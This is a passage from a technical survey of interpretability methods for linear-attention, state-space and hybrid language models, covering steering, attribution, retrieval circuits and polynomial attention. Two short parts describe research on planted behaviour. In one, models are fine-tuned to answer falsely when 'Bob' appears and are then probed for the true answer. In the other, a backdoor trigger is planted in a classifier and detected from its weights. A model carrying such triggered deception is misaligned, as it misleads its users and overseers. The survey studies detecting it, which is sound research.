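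Steering changes a model's behavior by adding a vector to the residual stream. The vector is the average difference between activations for answers that show a behavior and answers that don't. Paulo and colleagues tested steering on seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy. It changed the probability of a behavior by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and had little or no effect on several behaviors in both models. The effects in RWKV were often smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent across layers.

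Adding a vector to a recurrent model's state can steer its output. In one example, a single addition at the end of the prompt made RWKV tell a story in French. One reason to expect recurrent models to be easier to steer is that the state compresses the whole past into one place. But steering the state and the residual stream together was only slightly more effective than steering one of them, possibly because a change in the residual stream already affects the state.

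The tuned lens translates the residual stream after each layer into a prediction of the next token, using a small linear map trained for that layer. In Mamba and RWKV, as in transformers, these predictions got steadily better with depth. At every layer, they were better than those of the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix without a trained map. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses mostly return the input token. This happens because Mamba, unlike the other models compared, uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, not because of its recurrent state.

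In the third test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentions "Alice" and incorrectly when it mentions "Bob". They then trained linear probes to find the correct answer in the residual stream, using only easy questions with "Alice". On hard questions with "Bob", the probes for Mamba ranked a true answer above a false one more than 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent, and the results for BTLM were similar.

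These experiments show that the tools still give useful results on recurrent models with billions of parameters. They provide less evidence about normalization, because a tool that reads the residual stream can work regardless of the rule the layers use to move information between tokens.

### Do the two kinds of model learn the same features?

Wang and colleagues also compared features by training sparse autoencoders with 24,576 features each on the residual stream after every layer of Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M. The two models share a tokenizer and a training dataset. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens.

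The average of these best correlations between Pythia and Mamba was 0.74. For comparison, the average was 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random seeds, and 0.81 between two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the match by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no similarity between Pythia and Mamba.

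Simple features raise the average a lot. More than 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match with a correlation above 0.95, and these mostly respond to single tokens, such as a particular punctuation mark. Any model that reads the same tokens would probably have them. More complex features mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, but they also matched less well between the two Pythia models trained with different seeds. More than 60 percent of all features matched Mamba about as well as they matched the other Pythia model. The models could still differ in features that the autoencoders fail to find.

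Nagaraj and colleagues (2026) report a much stronger result in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They matched features in the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and describe 99.98 percent of Mamba's features as aligned. They compared features using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is.

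The numbers do not support this description. A pair counts as aligned if its similarity exceeds 0.35, and the best match in the whole study was 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a similarity of 0.35 means that they coincide on only 52 percent of their tokens. Nagaraj and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing the data and did not measure how similar unrelated features would be. Chance alone could produce such values. Two unrelated features that are each active on 52 percent of all tokens would have a similarity of

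0.52² / (0.52 + 0.52 − 0.52²) ≈ 0.35

The narrow range is also suspicious. All but three of the 12,288 Mamba features had a best match between 0.35 and 0.41, whereas Wang and colleagues found many nearly perfect matches and many poor ones. The range may be narrow because most features in this study are active on a large share of tokens and so overlap with some Pythia feature by default. The three exceptions fit this explanation, because at least two respond to something specific, such as the heading of a Wikipedia article's list of external links. A test with shuffled activations would settle the question.

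Nagaraj and colleagues also suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces it to combine unrelated formatting details in one feature. They base this on one pair of features. They acknowledge that a smaller autoencoder would also produce mixed features, and Mamba's had 12,288 features while Pythia's had 32,768. Wang and colleagues' study remains the better evidence, although both studies used very small models.

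### Tracing an answer through the memory

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a model's response back to the words of its prompt, through both softmax layers and Gated DeltaNet memories. The method runs the model twice on a fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with the words in question masked. It then divides the difference in the response's log-probability among the masked words. A word with a positive share supports the response, and a word with a negative share opposes it.

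Ordinary gradients can't divide the difference exactly, because they describe only tiny changes. Suppose an attention weight is 0.6 in the original run and 0.2 in the masked run, and the value it multiplies is 3 and 1. The product falls from 1.8 to 0.2, a difference of 1.6. Gradients at the original point predict 0.4 × 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4. DeltaTrace uses the averages of the two runs instead:

0.4 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6

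The change in weight and the change in value each get 0.8, and the shares add up exactly to the total. Applying such rules backward through every operation gives each word its share.

In a Gated DeltaNet layer, masking a word can change the values, keys, queries, forgetting gates and writing strengths at once. An earlier word also affects the output through every update that follows it. DeltaTrace passes attribution shares backward through these updates, from when the model reads the memory to when it wrote to it. The joint changes can be split in two natural ways, depending on whether the original or the masked run supplies the fixed factors, and DeltaTrace averages the two.

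In the two-item memory, the second token's contribution was +0.6 or −1.2, depending on the intervention. DeltaTrace avoids this ambiguity by always using masking as the intervention. It still splits joint changes by convention, so the shares could add up without being right.

Liang and colleagues therefore tested the shares on Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model, using 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They compared DeltaTrace with FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method. The table shows how much of the relevant text each method ranked among the most important parts of the prompt.

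| Task | Share of the prompt selected | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find 2 values of one key | 10% | 60.5% | 83.5% |
| Find 8 values of one key | 10% | 22.3% | 26.4% |
| Find the values of 8 keys | 10% | 10.7% | 14.6% |
| Follow a variable through 10 assignments | 30% | 81.9% | 94.2% |
| Find all facts needed for a question (HotpotQA) | 30% | 58.3% | 95.8% |

Finding relevant text does not prove that the model used it, so another test masked the highest-ranked words step by step and measured how quickly the response became less likely. DeltaTrace's ranking did better than FlashTrace's on 9 of the 13 tasks.

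They also applied DeltaTrace to Qwen3-8B, a pure softmax model. DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text in the hybrid model on all 11 tasks where this was measured, but its masking-test scores were worse on the hybrid for 11 of 13 tasks. The models differ in size, training and responses, so neither result shows which architecture is easier to explain. According to *What Broke & Why*, a quarter of Qwen3.5's layers use softmax attention. Those layers may do much of the retrieval. If so, the tests provide little evidence about how accurately DeltaTrace follows information through the recurrent memories.

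### What gets harder to read

Of the four measures of legibility, only the visibility of weights clearly gets worse, and this follows from the architecture. Researchers can compute the missing weights, but these can be negative, don't add up to a fixed total and, in Mamba, are often offset by one token. Better software can correct the offset and reduce the number of maps, but it can't turn the weights into shares of a fixed total.

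The evidence is mixed on whether recovered weights are faithful. In comparisons on image models, they did about as well as softmax weights in two of three cases and clearly worse in the third. The delta rule adds a difficulty because removing one token can change the weights of earlier tokens.

These studies show no sign of a decline for small circuits, but none of them measured circuit sizes in matched models with equal loss. Mamba's induction takes two steps, as in a transformer, though both steps can fit into one layer instead of two.

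Tools that work on the residual stream mostly still work on linear-attention and state-space models. Recurrent models score low on interpretability partly because some of the tools they need did not exist yet, and DeltaTrace fills one of those gaps. But a tool that runs without errors can still give misleading results. The intervention that correctly identified induction in softmax models missed it in Mamba, and Arora and colleagues found it when they looked inside the layer.

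## Models that mix linear and softmax layers

Developers who use linear attention in large models usually keep some softmax layers to make up for the weak recall of a fixed-size memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B, from February 2026, is a typical hybrid. Its 60 layers form 15 groups of four, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one softmax layer with an output gate. As Raschka explains, only the 15 softmax layers store keys and values for every token.

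A softmax layer in a mixed model can look up any earlier token, but it computes its queries and keys from a residual stream that the linear layers below it also write to, so it is not obvious which kind of layer is responsible for what.

### Ratios in current models

The table lists open-weight hybrids from 2026, mostly from the second half of the year, with layer counts from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. KDA is Kimi Delta Attention, a variant of Gated DeltaNet.

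| Model | Developer | Release | Linear layers | Softmax layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | February | 45 Gated DeltaNet | 15 | 3:1 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | June | 48 Mamba-2 | 12 | 4:1 |
| Solar Open 2 | Upstage | July | 36 KDA | 12 | 3:1 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July | 69 KDA | 24 | 2.9:1 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash | Ant Group | August | 35 KDA | 7 | 5:1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | August | 48 Gated DeltaNet | 16 | 3:1 |
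| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | August | 34 KDA | 11 (sparse) | 3.1:1 |
| Larger successor to Ling 3.0 Flash | Ant Group | October | 63 KDA | 9 | 7:1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | November | 69 KDA | 24 (sparse) | 2.9:1 |

Kimi K3 stores compressed keys and values in only its 24 softmax layers, which takes 27 KiB per token, or 27 GiB for a text of about a million tokens. If all 93 layers stored them, it would need about 105 GiB.

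Two of the models also reduce the computation in their softmax layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, a learned indexer in Kimi K3.1 Pro selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, and the softmax layers attend only to those. GLM-5.3-Flash combines KDA with the same kind of sparse attention.

The best ratio of linear to softmax layers is uncertain. In *Every Attention Matters*, Han, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of training loss against computing power for several ratios. Hybrids did better than pure softmax models, and a 7:1 ratio worked well with large amounts of computing power. They chose 7:1 for a model with 104 billion parameters and 4:1 for one with 16 billion, and each model has four softmax layers. But training loss doesn't predict recall well, since fixed-state models can match softmax models on perplexity and still retrieve much less.

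Several developers use only softmax attention. MiniMax's M1 was a hybrid, but M2.5 (February 2026) returned to full attention for reliability, according to *Qwen3.5* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face. MiniMax's later models, M3 in June and another in October, use sparse softmax attention instead of linear layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 family includes hybrids with Mamba-2, but its 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 model has 64 softmax layers and no linear ones. Mistral's trillion-parameter model from October and Z.ai's GLM-5.4 from November also have no linear layers, although Z.ai had used them in GLM-5.3-Flash three months earlier.

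Some developers avoid hybrids because they can be hard to train. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites three earlier reports, including the one on GLM-5, in which developers ran into this difficulty and settled on full or sparse attention. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not publish the attention design of their leading models, so outsiders don't know whether the strongest models are hybrids.

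### Removing the softmax layers

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, tested which layers retrieve information in three hybrids: the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of RecurrentGemma, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, which has 51 billion parameters. They hid a fact at ten depths in irrelevant texts of ten lengths, up to 4,096 tokens, and asked the models for it. When they set the output of every attention head to zero while the model wrote its answer, accuracy fell to 0 percent in all three. Giving the model the text and the question twice, which helps pure recurrent models, did not restore accuracy.

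Michalak and Abreu then kept the k heads with the lowest entropy in each layer, those that concentrated most on a few tokens, and removed the rest. Jamba has only four attention layers of 32 heads each, and they report that keeping five heads per layer, about 15 percent, was enough for nearly perfect retrieval. The exact threshold is unclear, because elsewhere they say Jamba's accuracy drops to zero at six heads per layer.

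Jamba's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by 6 points with these five heads and by about 42 points without any attention. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, both versions lost less than 10 points. The softmax layers therefore matter for more than finding hidden facts, though a multiple-choice test may also depend on retrieval because the model has to connect an answer with its letter.

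A further experiment tested the attention weights directly. The smaller RecurrentGemma normally found the hidden fact 50.3 percent of the time. Michalak and Abreu changed its weights only while it wrote the answer:

- Setting the weights on the hidden fact to zero lowered accuracy to 3.7 percent.
- Setting all other weights to zero raised accuracy to 85.7 percent.
- Keeping only the hidden fact but giving all its tokens equal weight lowered accuracy to 3.7 percent.

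The weights are faithful in this case, since those that look important are important and the rest mostly interfere. Copying probably explains the third result. To repeat a sentence, a head has to attend to the sentence's tokens in order, and equal weights don't indicate which token comes next.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that the two kinds of layer have completely separate functions and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval. Their experiments support only part of this. Removing attention shows that retrieval depends on it, but retrieval could also depend on the recurrent layers.

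### Linear layers build the query

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) intervened on the linear layers instead. They studied Qwen3.5 models, which use Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids, which use Mamba-2. They gave the models eight key-value pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Each prompt also included the start of the answer, so that the next token should be the value. The four models in the main experiments got at least 99 percent right.

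The first experiment removed the upper layers of the 32-layer Qwen3.5-9B and decoded the answer from the layers that remained. Retrieval stayed at chance until the remaining layers included layer 19 (counting from zero), which is a softmax layer. This fits the earlier finding that softmax layers do the retrieval.

They then set the outputs of the linear layers to zero, one block of three at a time. Zeroing the first block lowered accuracy to 1 percent, and zeroing only the first layer lowered it to 5 percent. The first block's role in retrieval seems simple, because replacing it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately did not reduce accuracy on this task, although it raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7.

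The block just before the lookup, layers 16 to 18, has the more specific role of helping layer 19 attend to the correct entry. When Zeng and colleagues removed it, layer 19's attention to that entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers made up for the loss, so measuring only accuracy would have missed the block's contribution.

To find out what the block contributes, they used pairs of prompts with the same list but different questions, such as one about "cherry" and one about "mango". They ran the "cherry" prompt, recorded the block's output at the last token, and inserted it at the same place in the "mango" prompt. The model then answered "steel", the answer for "cherry". This worked for 99 percent of prompt pairs. Transplanting the output of any other block, or of any single layer within this block, had no effect.

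Further interventions traced the mechanism:

1. With a query computed without the block, layer 19 gave the correct entry the most attention in only about half of the prompts. With keys computed without the block, it still did so in every prompt. The block therefore acts mainly on the query.
2. Zeng and colleagues stopped both prompts one token before the end, copied the block's recurrent states from the first to the second, and let the second continue. The answer changed in 99 percent of pairs.
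3. Copying the block's input at the last token instead, while leaving its states alone, never changed the answer. The information about which key to look up therefore comes from the recurrent state.

The transplants are stronger evidence than the removals, because damage to a model can make it fail for many reasons but is unlikely to make it give the answer to a different question.

Zeng and colleagues also moved blocks between model families. They replaced two blocks in the 7-billion-parameter Granite model with the block from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two residual streams, and trained neither model further. Accuracy was 94 percent, compared with 0 percent without a replacement and 18 percent when the inserted block's recurrent layers output zero. The transfer mostly failed in the opposite direction, where accuracy after layer 19 was 46 percent with Granite's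 blocks, 35 percent with no replacement and 75 percent in the intact model.

These results contradict the claim of complete separation, at least for Qwen3.5 and Granite, because the linear layers determine which entry the softmax layers retrieve. Michalak and Abreu studied different models, and nobody appears to have tried similar transplants in RecurrentGemma or Jamba.

The task is also easy for a recurrent state. The supplied start of the answer repeats the key, so the state has to carry one word across only a few tokens. If the clue to what the model should look up came thousands of tokens earlier, softmax layers might also have to help build the query.

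### One block or several

The number of blocks that build the query differs between models. The next table covers six Qwen3.5 models. Its last two columns show accuracy after removing these blocks and the share of answers that changed when Zeng and colleagues transplanted the blocks together.

| Model | Blocks that build the query | Accuracy after removal | Answers changed by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
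| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B (mixture of experts) | 3 | 34% | 75% |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block sets the query for the first lookup layer, which influences the later ones. In the two largest models, different blocks guide different lookup layers, and no single block can change the answer. Removing all five blocks from the 27-billion-parameter model would make them seem unimportant, even though they guide the lookup layers. Factors other than size also matter, since the mixture-of-experts model depends on its blocks much more than the dense 27-billion-parameter model does.

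### Mixing attention types within a layer

A hybrid can also combine both kinds of attention in the same layer. Tan and colleagues did this with Qwen3-1.7B, a pure softmax model, after observing that only a few heads in each layer contributed much to retrieval. They kept softmax for the most important heads and converted the rest to Gated DeltaNet.

To choose the heads, they used pairs of prompts with different answers and replaced one head's output with its output from the other prompt. They held the outputs of later attention layers fixed so that later heads could not compensate. Then they looked for earlier heads that influenced the answer through the heads they had already found. For retrieval, about two rounds of this search were enough. They also considered general abilities in the final ranking.

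The two types of head produce outputs of different sizes, so the model rescales each head's output to a standard size and multiplies it by a learned number. Choosing heads by causal intervention let the model use softmax attention in only an eighth of its heads, with linear attention in the rest, and still match the long-context performance of a hybrid that was trained with the same method and used softmax in a quarter of its layers.

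The result is independent evidence that retrieval depends on a small share of heads. Knowing which heads kept softmax also gives researchers a starting point, but training after the conversion could move functions between heads. The linear heads may still help build queries.

### Reasoning training can damage long-range recall

A model with few softmax layers may be fragile if later training changes them. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hybrids converted from softmax models on written-out solutions to mathematical problems, a common way to improve reasoning. The table shows how often, in percent, each model found an item hidden in 256,000 tokens of ordinary text.

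| Model | Number: before | After training | After repair | Random code: before | After training | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-2B | 56.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 | 23.4 | 10.6 | 30.2 |
| HypeNet-5B | 93.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-9B | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | 22.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 40.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 |

The repair, called QK-Restore, restores the softmax layers' query and key matrices to their values before fine-tuning. It changes nothing else and requires no further training. At this length, it helped much more with codes than with numbers, though on shorter texts it could work well for numbers too. At 128,000 tokens, HypeNet-2B's accuracy fell from 88.0 to 48.4 percent with fine-tuning and recovered to 83.2 percent after the repair. The repair also preserved most of the gain in reasoning. HypeNet-9B's score on a mathematics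 test rose from 17.6 to 39.8 percent with fine-tuning and was 37.6 percent after the repair.

Restoring the value matrices instead made recall worse, which supports the idea that the damage lies in which tokens the heads attend to. The attention maps also support this, since 25 of 32 heads in the most affected layer of HypeNet-5B attended to closer tokens after fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by arguing that each reasoning step depends mainly on the one before. They prove that if the steps form a Markov chain, where each depends only on the previous one, the training signal for an attention score shrinks at least exponentially with the distance between the tokens. Training would then adapt queries and keys to nearby tokens. But they also found that reasoning text resembles itself over longer distances than ordinary prose does, about 172 tokens compared with 115, so it is less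 clear that reasoning data are unusually local.

Other training data had different effects. Ordinary instruction tuning raised HypeNet-9B's accuracy on codes at 256,000 tokens from 52.0 to 86.8 percent. Training on worked solutions, including some to coding problems, lowered it to 40.6 percent but raised HypeNet-5B's from 75.2 to 91.4 percent. The main experiments include only converted hybrids, so they don't show whether pure softmax models, or hybrids trained from scratch such as Qwen3.5, are equally vulnerable.

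Zeng and colleagues' results suggest why the repair from QK-Restore is often incomplete. A head's query depends on both its query matrix and what the linear layers have written to the residual stream. QK-Restore restores the old matrix but leaves the linear layers changed, so the matrix may receive inputs unlike those it was trained on. Also restoring the linear layers before each lookup would test this explanation.

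### Reading a hybrid's attention maps

A researcher who wants to know where Qwen3.5-397B finds a piece of information has 15 layers of attention maps to search instead of 60. Retrieval in an ordinary softmax model may also depend on a few heads, but they could be in any layer. The RecurrentGemma experiments suggest that the attention weights that remain in a hybrid can be faithful.

The maps are less informative about why a head attends to a token. In a softmax model's induction circuit, the earlier head that prepares the match also has an attention map. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19's map shows attention to the entry for "mango", but the three layers that direct it there produce no maps. Researchers could recover weights from these layers' update rules, but the layers have an effect only together, so even three accurate maps might not show what they do jointly.

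Causal interventions still work without attention maps of the linear layers. Zeng and colleagues found the mechanism by transplanting outputs and recurrent states. This takes more preparation than reading a map because the researcher needs matched prompts and a guess about which layers act together. Nobody appears to have compared the size of retrieval circuits in hybrid and pure softmax models with equal loss, so it is unclear whether the hybrid's circuit is smaller or only easier to locate.

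Sparse softmax layers add another hidden step, in which an indexer selects the tokens each query can attend to. For a text of a million tokens, each query in Kimi K3.1 Pro can give weight to at most 0.2 percent of them, which makes the attention maps much easier to inspect. But a token can be missing from a map either because the head gave it a low score or because the indexer never selected it. Researchers would have to examine the indexer's scores to tell these cases apart.

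## Polynomial attention: dropping normalization to make a model analysable

Researchers needed many transplants between matched prompts to find out what the linear layers in Qwen3.5 do. Some researchers would rather build models whose computation they can derive from the weights alone. Softmax makes this hard, so they replace it with attention that uses only multiplication and addition.

### Why softmax weights don't split into parts

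Without QK-norm, an attention score is an exact sum of contributions from pairs of features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the attention weights can't be broken down into the same kind of sum.

The three tokens with scores of 2, 0 and −1 have softmax weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Replacing the third token with one that has a score of 1 changes the weights to 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The first token's weight falls although neither that token nor the query has changed.

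Suppose two features each contribute 1 to the first token's score of 2. With the original third token, removing either feature lowers the weight by 0.18, but removing both lowers it by 0.42, so the separate effects don't add up to the combined effect. With the new third token, removing one feature lowers the weight by 0.24 instead of 0.18. A feature's effect on a softmax weight therefore depends on the other features and on every other token in the text.

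### Explaining scores feature by feature

Anthropic's researchers work with the scores instead. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, plus a bias and an error. A head's score is then

s = Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (uₐᵀ M u_b) + terms with the bias or the error

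where fₐ and g_b are the strengths of features at the current and the earlier token, uₐ and u_b are their directions, and M is the head's query-key matrix. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features produced the score. Kamath and colleagues call these terms query-key attributions.

The researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads that copy the name attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles specifically. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of 3 to 10 percent of heads, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. When they also froze the other heads' attention patterns, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get this effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

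Another prompt asked whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, pairing "banana" with "yellow" raised the score and pairing it with "red" lowered it, while other heads did the reverse. Weakening a "yellow" feature in the queries and adding a "red" one moved attention from the first group of heads to the second and changed the answer from yes to no. Kamath and colleagues' results for a prompt about opposites agree with Draye and colleagues' findings in their sparsified GPT-2.

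The method explains the scores but not the competition between tokens that turns them into weights. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms at every position, including negative ones, but they have no automatic way to identify which terms kept a head from attending elsewhere. The largest terms may also have no effect on the weights. In the example, a feature that adds 3 to all three scores raises the first from 2 to 5 and so accounts for most of it, but changes no weight. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that some query features have nearly uniform effects like this, which disappear in the softmax.

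Franco and colleagues rank contributions by their effect on the final attention weight. They remove each contribution and recompute the softmax, whereas their earlier method used a linear proxy for the weights. The new circuits are typically 2 to 10 times smaller, partly because the new method defines contributions more precisely. Each explanation holds only for one prompt, because the weights depend on the other tokens in the text.

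### Attention built from products

The simplest polynomial rule squares each score. Bilinear attention gives each head a second set of queries and keys and multiplies the two scores:

squared: wᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)²

bilinear: wᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ)

*Rethinking Attention* (Saratchandran, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the cube of the score divided by the square root of the text length n. The table shows the results of these rules for the earlier example, with 1, 1 and 2 as the assumed second set of scores for bilinear attention.

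| Rule | Weights for scores of 2, 0 and −1 | Weights if the third score becomes 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |
| Squared | 4, 0, 1 | 4, 0, 1 |
| Bilinear | 2, 0, −2 | 2, 0, 2 |
| Cubed, divided by √n | 4.6, 0, −0.6 | 4.6, 0, 0.6 |

Under the polynomial rules, the third token does not affect the other tokens' weights. But the weights don't have to add up to 1, some can be negative, and squaring gives scores of −1 and 1 the same weight.

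Polynomial weights still contain interactions between features, but expanding the polynomial gives each interaction its own term. If two features each contribute 1 to a score of 2, the squared weight is (1 + 1)² = 1 + 1 + 2. Each feature adds 1 on its own and the pair adds another 2, whatever the rest of the text. Expanding an exponential this way would take infinitely many terms.

Polynomial attention is worse than softmax at picking out one token among many. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10, and 1,000 others have scores of 1 or −1 in equal numbers. Softmax gives the relevant token 93 percent of the weight. With squared attention, the relevant token gets a weight of 100 and the others get a total of 1,000. The relevant token can still dominate the output if the other tokens' value vectors largely cancel.

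### From weights to a polynomial

In a bilinear attention layer, each term of the output multiplies two queries, two keys and a value. All five are linear in the residual stream, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. To make the whole model a polynomial, researchers also replace the MLPs with bilinear layers:

B(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

L, R and D are learned matrices, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. If L computes a + b and R computes a − b, their product is a² − b². The coefficients show, before anyone runs the model, that a and b contribute separately and in opposite directions. For a single output, the coefficients form a symmetric matrix, so one can rewrite the output as

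Σᵢ λᵢ (uᵢ·x)²

where each uᵢ is a direction in the input and λᵢ is its effect. Pearce et al. (2024), in *Weight-Based Decomposition*, use this kind of decomposition, which is exactly equivalent to the layer's computation. They found promising signs of interpretability in shallow image classifiers and small language models, and they also fine-tuned the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama into bilinear variants.

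A polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial, so a stack of polynomial layers is also polynomial. Ordinary layer normalization breaks this property because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

### Do polynomial models perform well?

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four language models with about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of softmax or bilinear attention with a standard or bilinear MLP. He compared how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear attention and bilinear MLPs needed about 4 percent more batches than the standard model.

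Riggs's own estimate is wider, from 15 percent worse than softmax to 10 percent better. The bilinear-attention models had about 10 percent more parameters, which favored them. Softmax benefited from training settings that others had tuned for it. Riggs also assumed equal time per step, although softmax ran much faster because its software was optimized. In earlier runs with models the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse. He suspects that the settings explain the difference, rather than a real improvement with scale, but he did not test this.

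All four models were judged on loss alone, which can hide weak recall, as the linear attention experiments showed. Bilinear attention is also less expressive than softmax attention. For n tokens, a head's matrix of attention weights can have rank n under softmax but at most d² under bilinear attention, where d is the head's dimension. This limit matters only for texts longer than d² tokens, which is about 4,000 when d is 64.

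Saratchandran and colleagues argue that polynomials can replace softmax because softmax works well by keeping the attention weights small overall, not by making them a probability distribution. Each row of softmax weights sums to one, so the squares of those weights sum to at most one. The size of the whole matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared weights, is therefore at most √n for n rows. Dividing the cubed scores by √n keeps their expected size within a similar limit at the start of training.

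In a standard image classifier, accuracy was 80.3 percent with softmax, 80.2 percent with the scaled cube and 78.1 percent with the unscaled cube. An object detector did not converge without the scaling. Scaled cubes also matched softmax on five long-sequence tasks. Some attention maps were easy to read despite negative weights. One head, for example, attended to image patches in the same row. None of these models had more than 100 million parameters.

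Polynomial attention can also make models faster. *PolySketchFormer* (2023) found that powers of 4 or more matched softmax in models like GPT-2 small, and its method approximates these powers to process long texts with less compute. But the method divides the attention weights by their total, so its attention layers are not polynomials.

### Comparing models without data

The main use of fully polynomial models so far is to measure how similar two of them are. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, treat each model's coefficients as one long vector and compute the cosine similarity between the two vectors. For a single layer, after merging equivalent terms, the result is 1 only if the two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. The comparison requires no test data, so it also covers inputs that a test set might miss.

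They tested this by planting a backdoor in a one-layer classifier of house-number digits. After further training, the model labeled 96 percent of images with a small black diamond as "9" and had 81 percent accuracy on clean test images. Similarity was lower between checkpoints from before and after the attack than within each group, by the amounts shown in the table.

| What the researchers compared | Drop in similarity |
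|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weight matrices | 0.15 |
| Polynomial coefficients | 0.24 |
| Polynomial coefficients for the output "9" | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs worked best, but only for someone who already knew the trigger. An investigator who didn't know it could still detect a change from the coefficients, but couldn't identify the trigger from them and would need an earlier, clean version of the model.

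The largest model tested was a language model with 2.9 million parameters and two layers of bilinear attention, without MLPs. Across 101 checkpoints, the coefficients showed several distinct phases of training, while other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. In a post with the same title, *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, the researchers say they did not explore what these changes correspond to.

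For deeper models, the measure is only approximate. Merging all equivalent terms would take too much computation, so the method merges them only within each layer. This approximation can fail badly, although the post calls it very tight. For example, a two-layer network can compute x²y² by squaring x and y and multiplying the results, or by multiplying x and y and squaring the result. The layer-by-layer formula gives these two networks a similarity of zero, even though they compute the same function. This may matter little for checkpoints from one training run, but it could mislead someone who compares independently trained models.

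### Exact explanations are not always better ones

In *Reading Why*, Tongloy, Pongsopa and Jomtarak (2026) tested whether an exact formula leads to better explanations of individual answers. They trained small polynomial and softmax transformers to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Attention in the polynomial transformers squares the scores and divides by their total, so these models are not yet polynomials. To explain an answer, the researchers fix every denominator at its value for that input, which makes the model a polynomial of degree at most 200. They can then split the answer's probability, measured from a fixed baseline, exactly among the words.

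They could not do the same with softmax. When they held its denominators fixed, the exponentials overflowed on most examples, and the calculation worked on only 4.5 percent.

To test the explanations, they deleted the word each method ranked first and counted how often the model's answer changed. Integrated gradients, the method behind the exact division, adds up a word's influence as the input grows from zero to its full value.

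| How words are ranked | Polynomial model | Softmax model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 44% | 32% |
| Gradient times input | 43% | 14% |
| Attention weights | 31% | 34% |
| Attention weights times gradients | 38% | 40% |
| Deleting each word in turn | 53% | 55% |

The polynomial model was easier to explain with gradients, but a simple gradient picked the top word about as well as the exact method did. Tongloy and colleagues conclude that exactness makes the word scores add up correctly but doesn't give the best ranking. The exact method was better at identifying unimportant words. Deleting the five words it ranked last changed 1 percent of answers, compared with 6 percent for the simple gradient.

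The attention weights themselves were no more faithful than softmax weights. Changing the attention rule alone is also not enough to get the benefit. In a related polynomial model, replacing only the MLP's products with a standard nonlinear function lowered the figure for integrated gradients from 45 to 27 percent.

These models had about 100,000 parameters, not counting their word embeddings. They were about 77 percent accurate, no better than a model that ignores word order, so the results provide little evidence about models that need attention to relate words to each other.

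### When the formula is too large to read

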